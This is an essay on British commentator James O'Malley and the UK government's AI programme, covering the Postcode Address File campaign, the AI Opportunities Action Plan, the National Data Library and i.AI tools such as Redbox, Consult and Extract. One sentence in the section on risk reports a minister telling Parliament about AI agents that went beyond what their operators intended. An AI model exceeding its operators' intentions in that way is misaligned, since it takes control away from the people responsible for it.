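# James O'Malley on the British government's use of AI

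## Who James O'Malley is and what he comments on

James O'Malley is a British freelance writer on politics and technology who publishes the newsletter *Odds and Ends of History*. He is enthusiastic about artificial intelligence (AI), and one of his subjects is the British government's use of it. He has also complained for years about how Britain manages its postcodes. The government set up a team to build its own AI tools in 2023, and in January 2025 it published the AI Opportunities Action Plan, a report by the technology investor Matt Clifford with 50 recommendations.

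### Career and politics

O'Malley used to edit Gizmodo UK, the British edition of the American technology site. He has also written for Inverse, a science and technology magazine, which lists The Spectator, Wired, The Telegraph and the New Statesman among his other outlets. According to Live Science, he has a master's degree in international relations and likes code. He wrote about government software well before ChatGPT. In 2020 he asked in The Spectator whether the NHS Covid app, a contact-tracing app downloaded more than ten million times in its first days, would make much difference. Later, for ITPro, he looked into who owns the data that companies use to train AI, after Elon Musk had claimed to own Twitter's data although the site's terms and conditions suggested otherwise.

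He hosts a podcast, *The Abundance Agenda*, with Martin Robbins. "Abundance" is a label for the view that rich countries have made it too hard to build houses, power stations and railways, and that most of their other troubles would ease if they built more. The newsletter has the same leaning. The index site Bored Reading lists a round-up from spring 2025 titled "Economic growth is core to a progressive agenda", next to an essay about a broken road in Ebbsfleet that nobody can fix. The road is a small example of a lack of what political writers call state capacity, a government's ability to carry out what it decides to do.

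O'Malley gave his fullest verdict on Keir Starmer's Labour government in *Why I'm worried that Nigel Farage will break the British state* (2025), a year after it took office. He thought ministers were "placing many of the right strategic bets" on growth, such as planning reform, and was annoyed with political reporters who asked why things were still bad after twelve months. He compared the moment to the first weeks of a Covid lockdown, when drastic measures were in force but the figures had not yet turned. He also saw a "sizeable chance" that the bets would fail because of events abroad, because the government moved too slowly for voters to feel any progress by 2029, or because Labour sabotaged itself. The passage does not mention AI, so it is evidence of his goodwill towards the government but not of his view of its AI policy. The closest he came to discussing that policy was in a notice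 for that week's podcast, in which he tried to convince Robbins that the new GOV.UK app "heralds a transformation of the British state".

In the essay, O'Malley worried mainly about what a government led by Farage's party, Reform UK, might do to state institutions. This worry is slightly at odds with his hopes for a more capable state, since whoever wins the next election will inherit whatever Labour builds.

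### The postcode campaign

O'Malley's best-documented activism concerns the Postcode Address File, the database of every building address in Britain. Royal Mail owns it and charges for access. In *Here's the plan to actually liberate the Postcode Address File* (2024), he put the price at around £6,000 a year for a lone developer whose app needs addresses, and called the fees a "tax on innovation".

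When a new house is built, the local council assigns its street name and number, and Royal Mail assigns its postcode. GeoPlace, which the state-owned mapping agency Ordnance Survey owns jointly with the association of local councils, assigns a Unique Property Reference Number, which identifies a single property even where a block of flats shares one postcode. Since 2020 anyone has been able to download these reference numbers for free. But they are of little use to a delivery firm until it can match them to addresses a driver can read, and for that it must pay Royal Mail, or pay Ordnance Survey for a product that contains Royal Mail's data under licence.

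O'Malley took his remedies from a briefing by Anna Powell-Smith, Peter Wells and Amber Dellar for the Centre for Public Data, a research group. The government could hand the file to a new public body, which would require legislation and, O'Malley estimated, cost in the low millions. It could leave the file with Royal Mail and order the company to publish it, perhaps under the same obligation that makes it deliver to remote islands, though Powell-Smith, Wells and Dellar feared this would leave some intellectual property restrictions in place. Or Ordnance Survey could buy a blanket licence and share the data with the whole country. O'Malley had no strong preference among these.

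In 2023, before this, he and three others had met Jonathan Reynolds, Labour's shadow business secretary at the time, to make the case. *Freeing the PAF*, the Centre for Public Data's account of the meeting, repeated O'Malley's phrase about a tax on innovation and added that the government has to pay the fees too, which makes its own work less efficient. Reynolds has since returned to the business brief. Times Higher Education reported his appointment to a combined business and science role in July 2026 (*Lucy Powell named education secretary as science department axed*, 2026).

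James Mackay, a reader who replied to *A significant UK think-tanking is backing the campaign*, a later O'Malley post, objected that postcodes are a method of directing mail, not geographical data, and that people already misuse them. He is right about what postcodes were for, but this does little to weaken O'Malley's argument, which concerns the cost of matching addresses to properties. A more sympathetic reader of the 2024 post raised a stronger challenge by asking for before-and-after examples from countries that had opened up their data. O'Malley asserts that free addresses would help the economy grow but doesn't estimate by how much. The open-data specialist Owen Boswarva lists O'Malley's intervention among the recent ones in a long campaign, and describes open address data as the movement's "white whale".

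The campaign shows the kind of problem O'Malley notices in government, though it isn't ostensibly about AI. Several organisations each hold part of something useful, and each has its own reasons to keep charging for it or to stay uninvolved. Nobody can supply the whole to a person who wants to build on it.

### His view of AI

O'Malley was arguing with AI's critics by the start of 2025. In late January the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that seemed to match its American rivals at a fraction of the cost, and some commentators concluded that the American firms had wasted their money. O'Malley replied with "DeepSeek isn't a victory for the AI sceptics", which Bored Reading lists with the subtitle "Am I mad... or is everyone else?" He pointed out that when computer chips became cheap, people found new uses for them, until even light bulbs contained semiconductors. He argued that cheaper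 AI might hurt shareholders for a while, but that people would use AI more and developers would spend the savings on better answers. A day or so later he titled his regular round-up "The left needs to learn to love AI", which Bored Reading also lists.

He made a personal case for AI in December 2025, in *How AI has made my life better*. He discussed only large language models, which are AI systems trained on large amounts of text that can read, summarise and write. ChatGPT runs on one, as do most of the tools the government has built for civil servants. The American commentator Molly Jong-Fast had posted that she saw no value in AI. This baffled O'Malley, who does a similar job and used ChatGPT "more or less constantly". He admitted that his "naive AI boosterism" made him an outlier among his friends and colleagues.

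Much of what he described is ordinary desk work. Before he writes about a subject such as Sunday trading law, he has ChatGPT summarise earlier attempts to change it. Before he interviews a politician for the podcast, he has it prepare a briefing on their positions. He writes his own prose, then usually pastes in the draft and asks ChatGPT to check the factual claims against the web, then to find missing words and grammatical errors. It also writes most of the code for his small programs, such as those that use an API, an interface through which one computer system requests data or actions from another. A good share of this resembles how a junior official prepares a minister for a meeting.

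Why, then, do other people get so little from it? O'Malley gave two reasons. The first was the model. He relied almost entirely on what was then OpenAI's most sophisticated one, GPT-5.1 Thinking, which is a "reasoning" model: it works through a problem at length before it gives an answer, where an "instant" model replies at once. He suspected that many sceptics had formed their opinion on older or instant models, such as the one behind the summaries at the top of Google's search results. He had a failure of his own to report here. When his partner could not fit a new door handle, he tried ChatGPT's live voice and video mode, which ran on the instant version, and it went round in circles repeating the same useless suggestions. (The solution turned out to be a mallet.)

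The second reason was how O'Malley used language models. He said he knew which kinds of question they got wrong and adjusted his trust accordingly. He accepted a list of sights in Tokyo without checking it. For anything he meant to publish, he opened the references and checked that the sources were credible and that the answer reflected what they said.

This is one man's testimony, and he calls it subjective. He did not time himself with and without the tool or count the errors that got through. He cites OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, but allows that the figure might be an overstatement. Such a figure is good evidence that people find the product worth coming back to, but weak evidence of how much time it saves them or how often it misleads them. His two reasons are both encouraging and cautionary for a government that wants its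 staff to use AI. If the benefit depends on having the best model and knowing when to distrust it, an official with an older model and no training may well have an experience closer to Jong-Fast's than to O'Malley's.

O'Malley compared AI to a washing machine, which would be useful to anyone who found one in their house, even if the most annoying people on Earth ran the washing machine industry. The comparison let him set aside whether the technology companies' investments are sustainable and whether their owners are a malign influence, which he acknowledged were open questions. That seems fair enough for a private user, but it is harder for a government to set these questions aside because it signs long contracts, spends public money and is answerable for other people's data.

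O'Malley expected the gap between users and non-users to become a new "digital divide", like the older one between people who were comfortable with computers and those who weren't. In *How I've used AI to improve my work* (February 2026), he suggested that one cause is that people don't know where to start with an AI that can do "anything". ChatGPT and its rivals open with an empty box and a question about how they can help, but no indication of what they can do, so he found it unsurprising that some people take them for a glorified search engine. A reader had made much the same point under the December post, saying that people without technical knowledge can't tell which requests will work, and if the first one fails, they reasonably conclude that the technology is bad.

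By then O'Malley had moved on to Codex, an OpenAI application for writing software. Once the user points it at a folder on a computer, it writes code and changes the files there without further help, whereas an ordinary chatbot only produces text for the user to copy. He called the latest version "incredible" and said that in a couple of weeks he had built several tools he now used regularly, though he kept the details for paying subscribers. He described himself as a hobbyist who had taught himself some coding as a teenager, so he knew better than most people what to ask for. The empty chat box is a problem for any employer that gives its staff a general chatbot, and one way to avoid it is to build tools that each do a single job.

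### The government programme and who runs it

The main steps up to the start of 2025 were these:

- **2023:** The government sets up the Incubator for AI (i.AI), a team of engineers who build AI tools for public bodies.
- **July 2024:** The new Labour government commissions Clifford to write a plan for AI.
- **13 January 2025:** The government publishes the result, the AI Opportunities Action Plan. Among other things it proposes a National Data Library, to make public sector data easier to find and use.
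- **21 January 2025:** The government publishes its digital blueprint, a plan for joining up its digital services, including wider use of One Login, a single account in place of many separate ones. It also launches an enlarged Government Digital Service (GDS).

In the same month, the government announced Humphrey, a set of AI tools for civil servants. GDS, the government's central digital team, dates from 2011. The new version of GDS absorbed i.AI, the Central Digital and Data Office and the Geospatial Commission, according to the government's page on the *Incubator for Artificial Intelligence*. It was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT).

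That arrangement lasted eighteen months. Starmer resigned on 20 July 2026 and Andy Burnham succeeded him (Xinhua, *British new PM Burnham forms new cabinet*, 2026). Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, left the government the same day, and *Liz Kendall exits government as her tech department faces the axe* (Young, 2026) reported that DSIT would be abolished. Two days later, the Cabinet Office set out where DSIT's work would go in *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). GDS moved to an expanded Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport. The Cabinet Office took over AI strategy, the adoption of AI across the public sector and the AI Security Institute, which studies the risks of advanced models. A new AI Taskforce would drive overall strategy from an office serving the prime minister and cabinet.

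Lisa Nandy is the secretary of state responsible for GDS, and Louise Haigh runs the Cabinet Office. Burnham promoted the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, to a cabinet role, as Deccan Chronicle reported in *UK PM Burnham Rewards AI Minister With Cabinet Role* (2026). In *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI*, however, Khan (2026) recalls Burnham saying that he had needed persuading to have a cabinet minister for AI. The official in charge of the taskforce is Ollie Ilott, whose appointment Civil Service World announced in *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026).

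The new division of responsibilities leaves i.AI in an odd position. As part of GDS it would go to Nandy's department, but its purpose, getting public bodies to use AI, now belongs to Haigh's, and the Cabinet Office did not mention the team by name. *AI strategy is only as strong as its digital and data foundations* (2026), a commentary in Civil Service World, warned that putting AI policy in one department and digital and data policy in another would make good decisions harder. O'Malley's postcode campaign is about much the same difficulty, except that the split is between Royal Mail, Ordnance Survey and the councils.

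## The AI Opportunities Action Plan and O'Malley's response

Starmer launched the AI Opportunities Action Plan himself and promised to make Britain a "great AI superpower". Clifford had written it as an independent report, so his recommendations were only advice until ministers accepted them. The government published its reply the same day.

### What Clifford recommended

Clifford's (2025) *AI Opportunities Action Plan* groups its 50 recommendations into three parts. Thirty deal with foundations, meaning computing power, data, skilled people and regulation. Nineteen deal with adoption, or getting public bodies and private firms to use AI. The last one is about British AI companies.

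His most concrete proposals concerned computers. He asked the government to expand the AI Research Resource, a set of public supercomputers for researchers and start-ups, at least twentyfold by 2030. He also proposed AI Growth Zones, where companies that build data centres would get quicker planning approval and help with clean power. In the third part he argued that Britain should be an "AI maker, not an AI taker". He doubted that investors alone would fund a challenger to the leading AI firms, and wanted the state to back national champions, much as Japan's industry ministry and Singapore's Economic Development Board did in the 1960s.

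Clifford complained that good AI projects in public services tended to stay small and isolated. To fix this, he proposed a method called "Scan, Pilot, Scale".

- **Scan:** Officials work out what AI can do and which public problems it might help with. Clifford wanted an AI lead for each of the government's "missions" (its main goals, such as economic growth), a central team to follow the technology, and regular talks with suppliers about what was coming.
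- **Pilot:** A department builds a tool, buys one or runs a competition, then tests it on a small scale and publishes the results. To speed this up, Clifford proposed a purchasing process that releases small sums quickly and adds controls only as the sums grow. He also proposed paying the government's AI specialists at least 75% of the private-sector rate.
- **Scale:** The government picks a few pilots that worked and pays centrally to spread them, so that each new hospital or council doesn't have to find the money itself. Clifford wanted the code to be reusable and the systems compatible.

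His example of the last stage was an NHS fund that gave twelve imaging networks, covering 66 hospital trusts, £21 million for AI that helps to read scans. It is a good example, but the NHS had started the fund before he wrote. His evidence for other uses was looser. He cited an estimate that AI cuts the time professional firms take to produce structured documents by 20 to 80%, a range too wide to use for budgeting.

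In the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan: government response* (2025), ministers said they intended to accept the recommendations on adoption in full, beginning by spreading successful pilots such as Caddy, a tool from i.AI. But they agreed only "partially" to create a licensed collection of British media for training AI and to look for new visa routes for graduates of leading foreign AI universities. They responded to Clifford's call for copyright rules on data mining at least as competitive as the EU's by pointing to a consultation.

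### The question about the chancellor

O'Malley wrote about the plan on 14 January, the day after the launch. He thought it "worth taking seriously" because its recommendations were likely to shape the government's long-term policy. The press conference exasperated him. Christopher Hope of GB News, a television channel, had used his turn to ask Starmer whether Rachel Reeves would still be chancellor at the next election. O'Malley thought this was maybe the dumbest question anyone could have asked at that moment, and blamed "lobby-brain", a reference to the lobby, the political reporters who cover Westminster. He then offered subscribers five questions about the plan that reporters could have asked instead.

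O'Malley was right about the plan's influence, as the government's reply had already made fairly clear. His complaint about Hope looks weaker now. John Healey presented the next big package of AI spending as chancellor, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026), and DSIT has been broken up. Who would be in office clearly did matter to AI policy, though that was hardly why Hope asked, and Starmer could not easily have given a useful answer.

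### What is the National Data Library?

In his publicly available writing, O'Malley discusses one part of the plan, the National Data Library, at more length. The idea slightly predates the plan, and the think tank Onward suggested a "British Library for Data" in May 2024. The following month, Peter Kyle announced the policy at London Tech Week, as The Entrepreneurs Network's *Data with Destiny* describes, and Labour put it in its manifesto. Kyle became technology secretary after the election.

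Some five months after the election, O'Malley, in *Nobody knows what the National Data Library is (not even the government)*, reported that he had spent a couple of months asking people who ought to know. Most of them shrugged. DSIT did not reply to his email. He did find several proposals, which differed a good deal:

- Onward wanted an organisation that would collect public data and clean it up for training AI. It might, for instance, hold anonymised NHS scans in one consistent format.
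- Emma Gordon, the director of Administrative Data Research UK, wanted secure systems in which approved researchers could analyse sensitive records.
- Theo Blackwell, London's chief digital officer, was building a London Data Library that left the data with its owners and gave users a single directory. Someone counting rough sleepers on Oxford Street would not need to know whether to ask the transport authority, the council or a charity.

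The first two would need a large staff or a secure computing service, while the third needs little more than a well-kept index. O'Malley concluded that the library was "little more than a cool-sounding phrase". He was lenient because Labour was new to office and the name at least showed that ministers wanted to use data better.

Experts had given the government much the same advice in private at a meeting in October 2024. They recommended that it define a clear mission, start small and avoid copying data that other bodies already held, according to the meeting notes in the Government Office for Science's *National Data Library* (2025).

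Clifford said the library should quickly choose at least five valuable public datasets to open to AI researchers, though he didn't name them. He also said it should decide what new data the state ought to collect and publish standards for releasing it. The government answered all six of his recommendations for the library with the same promise, that DSIT would "explore how" to act on them and publish details by summer 2025.

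In February 2025 O'Malley made his own suggestion, which Bored Reading lists as "Here's a pitch for what the National Data Library should actually be", subtitled "Do you want to be a National Data Librarian?" The Tony Blair Institute used the same job title for officials who would work across government to speed up the release of data, but the subtitle alone doesn't establish that O'Malley meant the same job.

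Tom Forth (2025), who writes about data and regional economics, read fourteen documents about the library and cited O'Malley's reporting, along with the data policy specialist Gavin Freeguard, as confirmation that nobody in government had a clear vision for it. Forth liked Clifford's target of five datasets because it was concrete, and his first choice was the archive of bus data. He wanted a small team, preferably in Leeds, to help data owners with the technical, legal and budget problems of releasing their data. He was sceptical of plans to sell government data because he had never seen such a marketplace work.

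### The launch, and the postcode test

The UK government published its *National Data Library: progress update* (2026) on 26 January. It put the library's funding at over £100 million and announced five trial projects, including one to identify households that need help with energy bills and another to make legal records readable by AI. None of the five was about addresses. The government also opened a survey on which public data people wanted.

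In *Bikes and battle cruisers (Odds and Ends #88)*, published two days before the survey closed, O'Malley (2026) urged his readers to respond and ask for the release of the Postcode Address File, which he called "one of our most critical national datasets". He pointed them to a guide by Peter Wells, who had co-written the briefing behind O'Malley's 2024 post.

The library opened later in 2026, before Starmer left office. It was a tidied version of data.gov.uk, the open-data site that Tim Berners-Lee had helped to start in 2010. By one count the old site had as many as 8,000 broken links. In *We finally (sort of) know what the National Data Library is*, O'Malley found the new focus useful but modest. On the same day ministers announced a pilot to link children's health, education and childcare records in Hammersmith, Leeds and Liverpool, which he pointed out had almost nothing to do with the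 library.

He also interviewed Ian Murray, the digital minister, and asked whether the library would be able to make other departments publish their data. Murray said the approach was "more carrot than stick" and that departments would join in because better data would save them money. O'Malley thought the lack of a stick was perhaps the biggest missed opportunity of the launch. He argued that GDS had been able to remake government websites in the early 2010s because David Cameron let it veto digital spending in every department, and that without a similar power the library's staff would struggle to persuade anyone.

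That is a fair reading of the history, but an order to publish data doesn't fund the work. The experts at the 2024 meeting had warned that cleaning and linking data takes time and money, and that departments should get something in return. Forth's offer of practical help addresses the same problem, and a department with a tight budget and a badly kept database may need that help more than the threat.

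O'Malley has raised the postcode file in each of these three posts. It is a good test of the library because its value is easy to see and fixing links would not release it. When O'Malley asked whether he would endorse opening it, Murray said only that data is "very valuable and very useful". Murray had no rule yet for deciding which data should be free and which should be charged for. He wanted as much data as possible to be open, but he also listed "monetisation" among the library's eventual uses, and those aims conflict over the postcode file.

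It also shows a limit to O'Malley's remedy. A power over departments and public bodies could cover Ordnance Survey but not Royal Mail, which still had the file in its "clutches", as he put it, at the time of the launch. Each of the solutions he set out in 2024 needs ministers to make a decision, and probably to provide money, which no team of data librarians could do.

### Risk and missing detail

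Other critics had broader objections to the plan. Scott Logic (2025), a software consultancy, found it upbeat but "rather silent on the risks". Andrew Rogoyski (2025), in *The UK government wants to unleash AI's huge potential*, welcomed it but wanted more care over safety and privacy. The law firm Hogan Lovells, in *Unpacking the UK's AI Opportunities Action Plan*, noticed that official language had moved from "safety and risk" to "opportunity and growth".

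"Silent" is too strong, since Clifford recommended more money for the AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) and new tools for checking that AI systems work as their makers claim. He justified haste as an "asymmetric bet". If progress in AI slows, Britain still benefits from today's systems and the infrastructure it has built. If progress continues, a country without a stake will leave the important decisions to others. This is a decent argument for investing, but it is much less relevant to the risk that a system leaks private records or treats people unfairly. Anyone who fears those harms would also worry about his suggestion that, if regulators proved too cautious, the government might let a central body license trials of AI products that override the rules of a particular sector.

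Ministers promised to consult on a law covering the most powerful models and to put the institute on a statutory footing. Their progress report a year later mentioned the institute's tests of 30 models and £240 million for the institute, but did not mention such a law.

By autumn 2026 the government was talking about risk more openly. In *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) told Parliament about AI agents that had gone beyond what their operators intended, including in incidents reported by the institute itself. A week later, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the Joint Committee on Human Rights judged that the government had concentrated on growth, although it had taken important steps on some risks, especially those to national security. The committee was more concerned about discrimination, privacy and people's ability to get redress, and found that no single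 body coordinates AI regulation. Healey's October package included another £120 million for the institute and £165 million for defence against biological threats, which addresses the worry about security much better than it addresses the committee's concerns.

The Open Data Institute (ODI), a non-profit organisation, supported the plan's direction but asked who would govern the library, how the public would influence it, what quality standards it would apply and where the money would come from. The government has since provided the money, guidelines for preparing datasets for AI, research on public attitudes and an advisory group of outside experts. Forth would have skipped some of this. He believes people care more about efficient and accountable government than about trust-building exercises, though he cites no polling.

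### How much the government has delivered

In *AI Opportunities Action Plan: One Year On*, published on 29 January 2026, the UK government assessed its own progress and reported that it had met its commitments on 38 of the 50 recommendations. The Stack's *Gov AI action plan turns one, what have they done so far?* attributed the accompanying online dashboard to the data science team at Number 10.

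Some of the results are substantial. AI now helps to read a third of NHS chest X-rays, or 2.4 million scans. The Isambard-AI supercomputer is running in Bristol, and the Sovereign AI Unit has up to £500 million to support British companies. But the count measures whether the government kept the promises it made in reply to Clifford, and a promise to "explore" something is easy to keep. Keeping a promise also doesn't always mean the work is finished. Ministers had designated the five AI Growth Zones and credited them with £28.2 billion of investment and more than 15,000 jobs, yet the same report lists getting them "from designation to delivery" as work still to do.

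Outside assessments in 2026 were mixed. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) gave the government a "solid C", perhaps a B minus, and noted that it had met only half of the recommendations on regulation. The trade association techUK welcomed the breadth of the programme in *Delivery must now be the focus of the UK's AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026). City AM's *'Ambition and delivery are not aligned'* (2026) reported that Britain's top AI firms had raised over £20 billion in private capital, but questioned whether the infrastructure was keeping up. In March, Capacity's *UK AI data centre investments* (2026) described a Guardian investigation into "phantom investments", which argued that some of the money pledged for data centres might not be new and that nobody could account for some of the jobs.

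The most basic criticism came from Feng Li, a professor at Bayes Business School, who objected in *The AI Action Plan and Britain's Narrowing Path for Sustained Growth* that the government was measuring activity, when the purpose of the plan was economic growth. The government's score of 38 out of 50 is therefore no evidence that the plan has worked. Li's objection doesn't prove that the plan has failed, because one year is too short to expect AI to show up in national growth figures.

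Ministers created a unit within DSIT to track the plan. At the last count, twelve recommendations were outstanding. In a written parliamentary answer from November, *Employment* (Fookes and Western, 2026), the minister Andrew Western confirmed that Narayan leads the AI taskforce.

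## The Incubator for AI and its tools for civil servants

In February 2025 O'Malley sold tickets to a London event with Alexander Iosad, director of government innovation policy at the Tony Blair Institute, on whether AI could help a state that had run out of money. In the notice for the event, *How AI can (maybe) fix the government*, O'Malley called AI the "one glimmer of hope" for public services, but warned enthusiasts that the job might be "a little trickier than opening ChatGPT and typing 'Fix the government'". He did not mention i.AI or Humphrey in the notice, and he gives no verdict on either in his freely available posts. But i.AI has spent three years on this harder work, so its results are a fair test of his claim that AI can "maybe" fix the government.

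### Hiring the engineers

Public bodies are under pressure to do more with less but avoid risk, so they have little room to experiment. The California Department of Technology's *The United Kingdom is building AI for the public good* (2026) recounts a talk that gave this as the reason i.AI exists. The government wanted strong engineers on its own staff who could experiment and turn what worked into tools for officials.

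Oliver Dowden, then deputy prime minister, said one of the team's first tasks would be to find out which government systems held data fit for AI. He hoped to remove "the things that annoy people most in their dealings with officialdom", chiefly delay. The first job adverts offered salaries between £64,700 and £149,990, according to ITPro's *UK Government starts to recruit Incubator for AI team*.

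In February 2024 Dowden announced another 40 posts, according to i.AI's first blog post, *Welcome to the i.AI*. Ministers had now promised a team of 70. By June 2025 i.AI had 46 people, and it had left about £5 million of its £12 million budget for 2024-25 unspent. Salaries are probably its largest cost, so the underspend looks more like a hiring problem than thrift. In mid-2026 the team had about 60 people, most of them from outside the civil service, according to i.AI's *About us* page. i.AI mentions, as an attraction for recruits, that former staff have gone to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which the government also has to compete with for staff.

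Computing's *Government tech plans at risk from lack of civil service talent* reports another difficulty besides pay. Laura Gilbert, who used to run i.AI, says that "not enough technical people work in the civil service" and that officials therefore don't understand technologists. Sixty engineers can build a useful tool, but they depend on other departments to test it, supply the data and change how departmental staff work.

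### Redbox, the chatbot

The name Humphrey comes from the BBC sitcom *Yes Minister*, in which Sir Humphrey Appleby does everything he can to slow the civil service down. AFP's *UK aims to quicken civil service with AI 'Humphrey'* (2025) noted the joke. Besides Redbox and Consult, Humphrey included Minute, which transcribes meetings, Parlex, which searches parliamentary debates, and Lex, which searches British law back to 1267.

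Redbox was the most general of these tools. A civil servant suggested it at a hackathon run by the data science team at Number 10. An official uploaded documents, such as policy papers, and typed a question. The software picked out the most relevant passages and sent them to a large language model, which used them to write an answer. This method, called retrieval-augmented generation, lets a model answer from documents that were not in its training data and makes it easier to trace a statement back to a page.

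NHS England's *Redbox Copilot* says the health service's main role in the project was to make sure that answers gave references and that these came through correctly. Officials could then open the references and check them, but the process did not require them to. According to DSIT's *Redbox*, the department's public record of the tool, users can employ it "the best way they see fit". O'Malley's later complaint about the empty chat box would apply to Redbox too.

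Redbox had more than 1,000 users in the Cabinet Office and DSIT in its early days, according to the Institute for Government, a think tank, and the total eventually passed 6,000. But Microsoft was selling a rival, Copilot, an AI assistant that works inside Word, Outlook and the other Microsoft programs that officials already use. From September to December 2024, while i.AI was still developing Redbox, GDS ran an experiment that gave Copilot to 20,000 civil servants in 12 organisations, as Kyle (2025) told Parliament.

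The tax authority, HMRC, then began with 32,000 Copilot licences and planned to have 50,000 in 2026. In *HMRC Launches Largest Government Copilot Rollout*, Horton (2025) called this the biggest deployment in the British government. Staff had to take a 90-minute course before HMRC switched on their licences. On 23 October 2025, three days after Horton's report appeared, i.AI announced on its *Insights* page that it was closing Redbox, and it retired the code in December.

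Murray, the digital minister, gave the official explanation the following spring in a letter to a committee of MPs. Global Government Forum's *UK closes AI pilots amid ‘strategic changes’ to prioritise legacy tech overhaul* (2026) reported that Redbox, Parlex, Caddy and Medguard, a tool for pharmacists, had all closed. Murray said the pilots had shown that AI could make offices more efficient, but that "more modern, widely available platforms" had superseded several of them. He wanted the engineers to work on "frontline big bets" in areas such as social housing and education.

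This is convincing for Redbox. A few dozen engineers could hardly keep a general chatbot as good as Microsoft's, and O'Malley's experience suggests that an outdated model can easily put people off AI altogether. Still, the Department for Business and Trade kept its version. *From Redbox to DBT Assist* (Dennen and Chernbumroong, 2026) explains that the department had spent two years adapting the software for staff who handle "Official Sensitive" information, which needs extra protection. By the time i.AI gave up the original, the two versions differed so much that the department renamed its own.

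The explanation fits Caddy less well. Caddy was an assistant for advisers at the charity Citizens Advice, and in January 2025 ministers had named it as one of the successful pilots they would spread first. It is odd for the government's own example of scaling to end up on the list, even though closing a pilot is a legitimate result of Clifford's "Scan, Pilot, Scale" method. It is also unclear whether Caddy has fully closed, because i.AI's home page, *Building a Better Britain with AI*, still displayed Caddy and Medguard among its projects in September 2026.

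In August 2025 James Lowe, who works on i.AI's products, described the trap of building an impressive AI demonstration that wins "kudos but no users". Redbox did have users, but another company sold much the same thing. Drawing on its trial projects across departments, the Government Digital Service announced in *What we learned from the Prime Minister’s AI Exemplars programme* (2026) that it would move towards fewer, larger projects, delivered in close partnership with the departments concerned.

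i.AI's newer work follows this pattern. It is testing AI tutors that could help up to 450,000 children on free school meals, and has 146 teachers building tests of whether such tutors are any good. Another project helps planners decide applications from householders by checking policies and drafting reports. The two older tools that Murray singled out for further development, Consult and Extract, each do one job that no ordinary office program does.

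### Consult and the 85,000 responses

When the government considers a new policy, it often invites the public to comment, and officials then have to make sense of thousands of responses. Consult uses a language model to read the written answers to each question and propose a list of themes, which officials edit and approve. The software then assigns each answer to one or more themes, and reviewers correct the assignments. Officials receive a count of how often each theme came up, but they still have to interpret the results and write the report.

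The first live test of Consult was on a Scottish Government consultation about regulating non-surgical cosmetic procedures. Consult analysed more than 2,000 responses, and expert reviewers also went through every one by hand, which gave i.AI a comparison. The reviewers had strong confidence in the themes, and their corrections barely changed the ranking of themes by frequency. They found approving the list of themes mentally demanding.

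This was a sensible design for a first test, though the ranking can miss errors in how individual responses are sorted. If Consult wrongly adds 20 people to a theme and wrongly leaves out 20 others, the theme's total doesn't change. That is acceptable for a minister who wants to know the main objections, but someone whose careful response was put under the wrong theme might object.

Three later trials provide a fuller picture, all of them from the summaries that i.AI publishes on its *Insights* page:

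| Consultation | Size | What i.AI found |
|---|---|---|
| Independent Water Commission | Over 50,000 responses | Reviewers left Consult's themes alone for 64–69% of responses |
| Disability benefits and employment support | Over 85,000 responses to questions, 125 reviewers | Reviewers left the themes alone for 73%, at 19 seconds a response |
| Digital inclusion | 800 responses | Officials found themes faster but had to read every response to write the report |

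In the water trial, at least one reviewer chose exactly the same themes as Consult for 83% of responses. That is higher than 64–69%, but the test is lenient because only one reviewer has to agree. In the benefits trial, i.AI found no evidence of bias.

Reviewers changed about a quarter of the responses on benefits, so they were clearly doing more than clicking "approve". But they were judging suggestions the software had already made, and people tend to accept a plausible answer they are shown. Nineteen seconds is also not long to reconsider one. A stricter trial would have some reviewers sort the responses without seeing Consult's answer, then compare the two sets.

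The digital inclusion trial is the least flattering and perhaps the most useful. The Institute for Government repeated the government's claim that Consult groups responses a thousand times faster than human analysts. That may be true of the computer's share of the work, but officials save far less time if they then read everything anyway. Checking the 85,000 benefits responses at 19 seconds each would take one person about 450 hours, which is modest for a consultation of that size but not negligible.

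i.AI and the innovation charity Nesta presented Consult to 144 members of the public in 18 discussion sessions and found strong support for it. Participants liked that humans oversee the tool and that it assists officials' judgement without replacing it. If the government cut the human review to save more time, it would remove one of the things they approved of.

Ten departments have now used Consult on 38 live consultations, according to Government Digital Service's *Innovation and prototyping*, which credits it with saving "tens of thousands of admin hours". i.AI's home page puts the saving at 200,000 hours. The larger figure would average more than 5,000 hours per consultation, or around three years of one person's work. A saving that large is conceivable for a consultation with 85,000 responses, but not for one with 800. The government plans to offer the tool to all central departments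 from 2027, subject to more testing. Consult still had a waiting list in 2026, according to AI Engineer's *Incubator for Artificial Intelligence (i.AI)*.

### Extract and the old planning maps

Councils keep many of their planning records as paper maps or scanned PDFs, which a computer can't use to find out which rules apply to a plot of land. Extract pulls the written details out of a scanned document, finds the boundary on the map and converts it into coordinates. A planner then compares the result with the original and corrects it. The council can display the finished digital record on a modern map or load it into other software.

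Doing this by hand takes one to two hours per document. When Starmer announced Extract in June 2025, the government said the tool had taken about three minutes in council trials. In May 2026 i.AI published an evaluation based on research with over 30 planning authorities and an analysis of more than 400 digital records. i.AI found that Extract was quick and often produced a good draft, but was "not suitable to be an automated solution", because planners had to review and correct the drafts to get good records. It estimated that Extract cut the total time by about half.

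A job that takes one to two hours by hand would take 30 to 60 minutes with Extract, at least ten times as long as the figure in the announcement. Both figures can be right, because the announced one measures only how long the software runs. The longer one measures how long the council waits for a record it can rely on, which is what matters to a planning department. Halving the work is still a very good result, and i.AI deserves credit for publishing an evaluation that made its own tool look less impressive.

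By mid-June the government had opened Extract to every planning authority in England, and by September more than 120 councils were using it. This is the clearest case so far of an i.AI tool getting through all three of Clifford's stages. Extract also has an advantage that Redbox lacked, because councils have a definite backlog of documents and anyone can check the software's work by comparing the new record with the old map.

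### Can AI save £45 billion a year?

Ministers often quote a much larger figure. Think Digital Partners' *Why the UK government must harness private sector AI innovation* (2026) reports DSIT's belief that AI could save the government more than £45 billion a year, and notes that i.AI's own projects have been relatively small. The figure comes from the government's January 2025 review of its digital services, which estimated what the whole public sector might gain by fully digitising its work. Not all of that gain can be credited to AI, because the estimate also covers other improvements, such as putting forms online and replacing ageing databases.

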